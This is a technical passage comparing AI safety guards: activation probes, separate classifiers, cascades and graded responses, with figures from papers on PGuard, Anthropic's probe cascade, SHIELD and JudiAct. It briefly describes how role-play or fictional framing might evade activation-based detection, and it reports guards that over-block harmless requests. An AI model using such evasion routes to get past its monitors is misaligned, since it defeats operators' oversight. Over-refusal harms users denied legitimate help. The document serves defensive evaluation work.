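The comparison with separate guards is less one-sided on accuracy. The table shows PGuard's average F1 on the 9-billion-parameter model, using its best variant in each row, which slightly favors PGuard.

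| | PGuard | Best separate guard in Alibaba's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text requests | 83.6% | 83.4% (Qwen3Guard-Stream) |
| Text replies | 86.0% | 88.1% (YuFeng-XGuard) |
| Image requests | 74.1% | 47.4% (Llama Guard 4) |
| Image replies | 79.8% | 50.5% (Llama Guard 4) |

On text, PGuard is about as good as a dedicated guard. Its large lead on images is weaker evidence, because it was compared with only two separate image guards, Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard, both from 2025. Newer guards do much better. PGuard's best F1 on VLGuard with this model is 83.7%, while SingGuard and SafeAtlas Guard score about 94% to 95% in their own developers' tests. On VLSBench, where the danger is in the scene, PGuard's best F1 of 76.3% means it caught about 62% of the items, compared with 92% for the smallest SingGuard. Developers usually get the best results from their own guards, but that probably doesn't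 explain gaps this wide. An operator mainly concerned about images still has reason to run a separate guard.

### Access against independence

A built-in detector needs the main model's activations. An operator who rents a chatbot over the internet normally can't get them, so only the provider could install one. Each new main model also needs its own layer selection and detector training, even within the same family. A separate guard keeps working after the main model is upgraded, though it may become less accurate as that model's outputs change.

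PGuard also depends on the guarded model representing the harm. *PGuard* acknowledges that an attack, possibly one using deep role-play or fictional framing, could evade detection by producing harmful behavior without a clear signal in the layers the guard reads. The paper's jailbreak tests use fixed collections of prompts, so they don't show how PGuard would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

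A similar problem could arise with pictures. If the guarded model mistakes a real handgun for a toy, a detector that reads that model's activations starts from the same mistake. A separate guard with a different vision encoder at least examines the image separately. Alibaba's tests don't measure how often this happens.

A detector built into the larger model can be useful alongside a separate guard. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic compared a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude Sonnet 4's activations, with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past its safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging the two classifiers, with every system set to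 the same false alarm rate on WildChat. Anthropic chose the averaging weights on the test data, which slightly exaggerates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The two separate classifiers are both Anthropic language models trained on the same kind of data. A guard from another developer might have added as much as the probe did, but it would have taken far more compute to run.

### Why the first stage has to be cheap

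Cascades are older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method by Viola and Jones for finding objects in pictures, in which a cheap first layer rejected most of the picture and left only the doubtful parts to more expensive ones. The cost is easy to estimate:

cost per item = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

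Anthropic built two cascades that show how much the first stage's compute matters. In the earlier one, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per item, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so passing on fewer items would have saved little.

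Anthropic then replaced the first stage with a probe. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The first term is therefore close to zero. Because the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, the total compute falls to about 0.055. This is an eighth of the compute the earlier cascade used, which matches the reduction Anthropic measured.

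The second stage does not simply overrule the probe. For the exchanges it receives, the system blends the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Here are all four systems in the paper, with the first generation's compute use set to 100. Newer, more efficient models account for part of the drop in the third row.

| System | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
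|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate input and output checks | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier. How much it reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Its 0.05% refusal rate is a nearly eightfold improvement on the 0.38% of production queries that Anthropic originally reported for the first generation, but it is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

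Fewer than one in a hundred of the queries that the probe passed on to the next stage ended in a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive. An operator should set the first threshold low, because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little more computation, while a harmful query that the probe misses gets no further check.

Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the first generation. The rate is lower, but one weakness is too few to establish how much lower.

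None of this applies directly to images, because Anthropic's system screens text and the paper includes no image tests. The system also covers only weapons of mass destruction, and a guard with a broader policy would refuse more requests.

### How much traffic reaches the second stage?

The savings from a cascade depend on how often the first stage calls for help, and this varies enormously with the traffic.

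| First stage | Second stage | Traffic | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard | YuFeng-XGuard | Alpaca answers | 0.215% |
| Anthropic's probe | Anthropic's classifier | real queries | about 5.5% |
| GLiNER Guard | YuFeng-XGuard | difficult multilingual requests | 43% |
| GLiNER Guard | YuFeng-XGuard | difficult multilingual replies | 35% |

Alpaca's answers are unusually clean. PGuard's variants flagged about 5% of the answers from real conversations in WildChat, which is close to Anthropic's figure and probably a better basis for planning.

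*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a text guard with 147 million parameters that forwards items it is unsure about to a larger guard, whether it leans toward safe or harmful. The second stage can therefore also catch harm that the first would have let through. When the first stage forwarded the shares shown in the table, the cascade reached an F1 of 77.4% on requests and 65.0% on replies. Forwarding 62% of requests and 58% of replies raised these scores to 81.1% and 70.2%. The large guard then checks most of the traffic, so a first stage this weak saves little on difficult material.

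Alibaba's team also tested its cascade for accuracy, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The average F1 rose from 95.16% with PGuard alone to 96.72%. All of the gain came from precision, as the recall limit implies. The published percentages fit a test with just 62 unsafe items:

| Arrangement | Unsafe items caught, of 62 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard alone | 59 | 3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 59 | 6 |
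| Cascade (both must flag) | 59 | 1 |
| Either can block (calculated) | 59 | 8 |

The improvement is therefore two fewer false alarms. Each guard caught 59 harmful items, and the cascade, which flags only what both guards flag, also caught 59, so the two guards must have missed the same three. Letting either guard block would have caught nothing extra and raised more false alarms than either guard alone. On this small test, at least, the reasoning guard helped clear harmless items but caught nothing the other guard missed.

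### Passing on the doubtful half

If a single-pass guard's scores are well calibrated, they can also be used to select which items to hand over. When Na set aside the half of the items on which ResponseGuard was least confident, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

The errors don't vanish, of course. If the confident half has an error rate of 5.5% and the overall rate is 17.2%, the doubtful half must have a rate of about 28.9%. What the operator gains depends on who judges that half:

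| Error rate of the second judge on the doubtful half | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% (perfect) | 2.8% |
| 15% | 10.3% |
| 28.9% (same as ResponseGuard) | 17.2% |

The second judge must therefore do well on the items that are hard for the first. For ResponseGuard, these are disproportionately items with images. Na suggests passing them to a heavier reasoning model or a person, but a reasoning guard with an equally weak vision encoder would probably be a poor choice, however long it reasons.

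Half of all traffic is also far too much for people to review. In the service with 10 million requests a day, it would take about 6,900 reviewers, each checking 720 items a day. An operator would probably set a stricter limit on what counts as doubtful, and ordinary traffic should contain fewer doubtful items than a safety benchmark does. Na doesn't report how the error rate changes when the guard passes on fewer items, such as 5%.

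### What should happen after a flag?

Blocking is the simplest response and the easiest to enforce, since the application only has to withhold the item. But it is crude. For example, a user who asks how much of a medicine to give a toddler and attaches a photograph of strong adult tablets needs a warning more than a refusal.

In *SHIELD*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) try to redirect such requests. A classifier assigns each request to one or more of 45 categories. Each category has an action (block, reframe or forward) and short instructions on what the chatbot should and should not do. For property crime, for example, the chatbot may explain how to prevent theft but not how to commit a burglary. If a request fits several categories, the strictest action applies.

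Ren and colleagues tested five chatbots on 100 items from each of five collections of attacks. The arrows show the change when SHIELD is on.

| Chatbot | Harmful answers | Meaningless answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 68% → 56% | 17% → 16% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 71% → 52% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% → 60% | 12% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 63% → 61% | 12% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 6% → 12% | 73% → 36% |

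Harmful answers became more common with two of the five chatbots, although Ren and colleagues describe the reductions as consistent. Llama 3.2 Vision did improve in one respect, because many of its meaningless answers became proper refusals. The results are probably mixed because SHIELD acts by adding instructions to the prompt, and the chatbot can ignore them, even when the instruction is "block". An operator who wants to redirect safely should check the answer afterwards. The classification step also takes 1.2 to 2.7 seconds. Every test item was an attack, so the results don't show how SHIELD affects ordinary requests.

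A guard can also learn to choose the type of response. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard called JudiAct to pick one of four actions: allow, warn, review or refuse. "Review" means asking for missing information, not sending the item to a human reviewer. In one of their examples, a user asks for the elevator and the picture shows a fire, so the chatbot should warn the user and explain how to get out safely. If the user asks about a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the chatbot should first find out what type it is.

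JudiAct writes three short notes, on what the input establishes, what condition the help depends on, and which rule applies. It then uses the notes and the original input to choose an action. Its F1, averaged over the four actions, was 75.3% for requests and 71.2% for answers, compared with 43.8% and 42.5% for the general model it started from. Guards trained to output only "safe" or "unsafe" did very poorly on the middle options, "warn" and "review". On requests, the 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL had an F1 of 0.5% for "warn" and 0% for "review". The choice is also hard for people, and two annotators initially agreed on the action for 85.5% of items.

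He and colleagues tested whether better choices lead to better answers by placing several guards in front of the same small chatbot and grading what the user would receive. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Guard | Avoiding harm, 5 tests | Helping appropriately in context, 4 tests | Average of all 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 67.2% | 72.3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni (7B) | 92.7% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
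| GuardReasoner-VL-Eco (3B) | 85.1% | 68.0% | 77.5% |
| JudiAct (4B) | 86.2% | 69.8% | 78.9% |

GuardReasoner-Omni prevented the most harm, but it blocked so much else that its overall result was barely better than using no guard. JudiAct had the best overall result, but it beat a smaller guard that can only block by just 1.4 points. On SIUO, a test of joint harm that requires answers to be both safe and useful, JudiAct lowered the score from 47.3% to 43.7%. It also takes about 4.5 seconds per check, so it would suit the second stage of a cascade better than the first.

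Human review makes most sense for decisions about people, such as suspending an account. Looking for repeated misuse, as OpenAI does for biological risks, helps filter out chance errors. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests at random, a user who sends 20 of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged three or more times.

But some users attract more false flags than others. PGuard flags about 15% of XSTest's harmless requests. At that rate, a nurse or security researcher whose requests all sound as dangerous as those would have about a 60% chance of collecting three or more flags in 20 requests. Adding a second detector would help such users less than the independence formula suggests, because detectors tend to raise false alarms about the same material. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation can often see that the user is a nurse.
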